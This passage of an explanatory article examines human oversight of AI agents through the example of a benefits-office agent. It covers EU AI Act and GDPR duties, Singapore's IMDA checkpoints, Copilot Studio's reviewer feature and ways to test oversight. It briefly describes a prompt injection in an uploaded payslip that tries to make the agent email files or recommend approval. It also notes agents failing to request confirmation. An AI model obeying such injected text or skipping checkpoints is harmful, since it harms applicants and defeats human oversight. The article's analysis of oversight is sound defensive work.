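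Article 26 also requires the office to monitor the agent and to suspend its use if the office has reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The office must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Applicants can then help the office find errors, because they know their own income and may spot a mistake sooner than the case worker.

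The office must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. That minimum may be too short if an applicant appeals after seven months, so an office that wants to be able to explain its decisions should keep the logs until the time for appeals has passed.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

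Providers of AI agents have obligations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act as well as the AI Act (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). The GDPR has applied since 2018, so the benefits office can't wait until December 2027 to think about oversight.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of housing benefit. These decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A public benefits office would most likely need to rely on a law.

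An office can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone click "Approve" without looking. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires meaningful review by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If case workers accept almost everything the benefits agent recommends, an applicant could argue by the same reasoning that the agent makes the decisions.

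Meaningful human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the agent stays high-risk under the AI Act no matter how good the reviewer is.

### Singapore's checkpoints and limits

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its framework for organizations that deploy agents. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, summarizes the framework's four parts in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Organizations should limit what agents can do, make people meaningfully accountable for them, apply technical controls, and give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

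For human accountability, IMDA recommends checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's next step. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that the checkpoints are meant for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behavior, because reviewing every workflow continuously is impractical at scale. The benefits agent could ask an applicant for a missing payslip without approval, but would need approval before refusing a claim or demanding money back. If it usually recommends refusing 15% of claims and one afternoon recommends refusing 40%, the increase should also trigger a checkpoint, even if each refusal looks reasonable.

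Limiting the agent's access reduces how much the reviewer has to catch. The agent could have permission to read tax records but not change them, and to open only the tax website and the benefits system. Even if an uploaded payslip contained a prompt injection with instructions to email the applicant's file to a stranger, the agent would have no email account to use. These limits would not stop an injection with instructions to recommend approval, since making recommendations is the agent's job.

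IMDA also warns of automation bias and alert fatigue among reviewers, and recommends auditing oversight with measures such as how often reviewers override the agent. This is more practical than asking people to stay aware of their bias, because the organization has to look at what reviewers do.

Like the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, though, the override rate is hard to interpret by itself. A low rate could mean that the agent is reliable or that reviewers are missing its errors. To find out which, the office would need to recheck a sample of decisions or include some test cases with known answers.

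The framework is voluntary, so an organization could add checkpoints but skip the audits. But IMDA can revise it quickly. It updated the framework on May 20, 2026, four months after publishing it, with new practices and case studies on subjects such as automation bias and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The EU AI Act's rules for the benefits agent will not apply until more than six years after the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

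### A named reviewer in Copilot Studio

Microsoft Copilot Studio, which organizations use to build their own agents, has a feature called human supervision that assigns oversight to a particular person. The feature is still in preview, and Microsoft doesn't intend it for production use. When a computer-use agent needs confirmation or more information, it pauses and emails a reviewer chosen in the settings. The benefits agent might ask whether two applicants at the same address belong to one household.

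The email contains the names of the agent and the tool, the question, a deadline, and a link to a record of the agent's actions. To answer a confirmation request, the reviewer types "Yes" or "No". If nobody answers in time, the run stops. This is a sensible default because silence never counts as approval, but the application could remain unfinished until someone notices. A reviewer can also type "Yes" without opening the record.

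The model decides when to ask, so it may ask needlessly or fail to ask when it should, which is the same weakness that OpenAI measured with confirmation recall. Microsoft warns customers not to rely on these requests as "a safety fail-safe", so the feature could not be the benefits office's only safeguard.

Review requests may also go to the wrong person. According to Microsoft's documentation, only the person who made the computer-use tool receives them and can see the detailed logs, with a limited exception when the agent runs on users' own credentials. According to an earlier version of the page, several reviewers could receive the email, but only the person who had started the run could see the details. In the benefits office, the tool's maker might be a software developer who doesn't know the housing rules. Assigning oversight to that person would probably not satisfy Article 26, which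 requires the assigned person to be competent.

In September, Microsoft (2026) listed a firmer control as in development. Organizations will be able to require approval every time an agent uses a particular tool, such as one that sends emails or processes payments, whether or not the model would otherwise request it. The reviewer can approve the action once, for the whole session, or refuse it. This should work well for tools with a single function. But an agent that works by clicking through web pages may use one tool for everything, in which case the setting would apply equally to refusing a claim and asking for a payslip.

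### Can oversight rules make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People can't reliably perform the oversight the policies expect, and the policies therefore give faulty or controversial systems legitimacy they haven't earned. An agency can defend its algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

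Because a case worker will review each recommendation, the city might buy the benefits office an agent that often misjudges seasonal wages. If the worker misses most of the errors, the review does little to protect applicants, but the system still meets a legal requirement and the worker's name is on every refusal. Without the promise of human review, the city might have rejected the agent or demanded a better one.

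Green argues that governments should make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than simply remove the reviewer. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the system.

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 describes human oversight as particularly important for the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. The Dagstuhl participants similarly call oversight the last layer of protection. In principle, then, the other requirements should keep the faulty agent from ever reaching the case worker. But this depends on how well those requirements work, and providers assess many high-risk systems themselves while most of the technical standards are still unfinished.

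Another reply concerns blame. In a talk at the seminar, Langer and Sterz argued that overseers are effective only if they have enough power over the system, enough information about the situation, and the right intentions. They consider being effective equivalent to having the right intentions and being morally responsible for the outcome. On this view, a case worker who tries to do the job well but has two minutes per application and no access to the tax record is not responsible for the errors that get through, and the office can't fairly blame them.

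The most useful reply is to test whether the oversight works. The Dagstuhl participants proposed measuring how well overseers detect and correct errors, how long they take, and how the system performs with and without them. They also planned a software toolkit for such tests. The benefits office could mix invented applications with known answers into the case workers' queue and record the results. It should repeat the test after several months, because workers may be more alert when the system is new.

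A test should also count the correct recommendations that workers overturn. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 applications a month and gets 3%, or 60, wrong. If case workers catch 40% of these errors, 36 remain. But if they also overturn 2% of the 1,940 correct recommendations, they add about 39 errors, for a total of 75, which is more than the 60 there would have been without review. If they overturned only 0.5%, the total would be about 46, and review would reduce errors.

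Whether the oversight is good enough depends on the kinds of errors as well as their total. Wrongly refusing a family's rent money is usually worse than wrongly paying it for a month, so an office might accept more errors overall in exchange for fewer wrongful refusals. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a value judgment. Article 14 doesn't include one, and a future technical standard may not either.

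Testing answers much of Green's first criticism, because an office can check whether people are able to do what the rules expect instead of assuming it. It answers the second only if the office acts on a bad result. That will be hard if the office has already bought the agent and reassigned half its case workers, so Green is right to want the evidence before an agency adopts a system.
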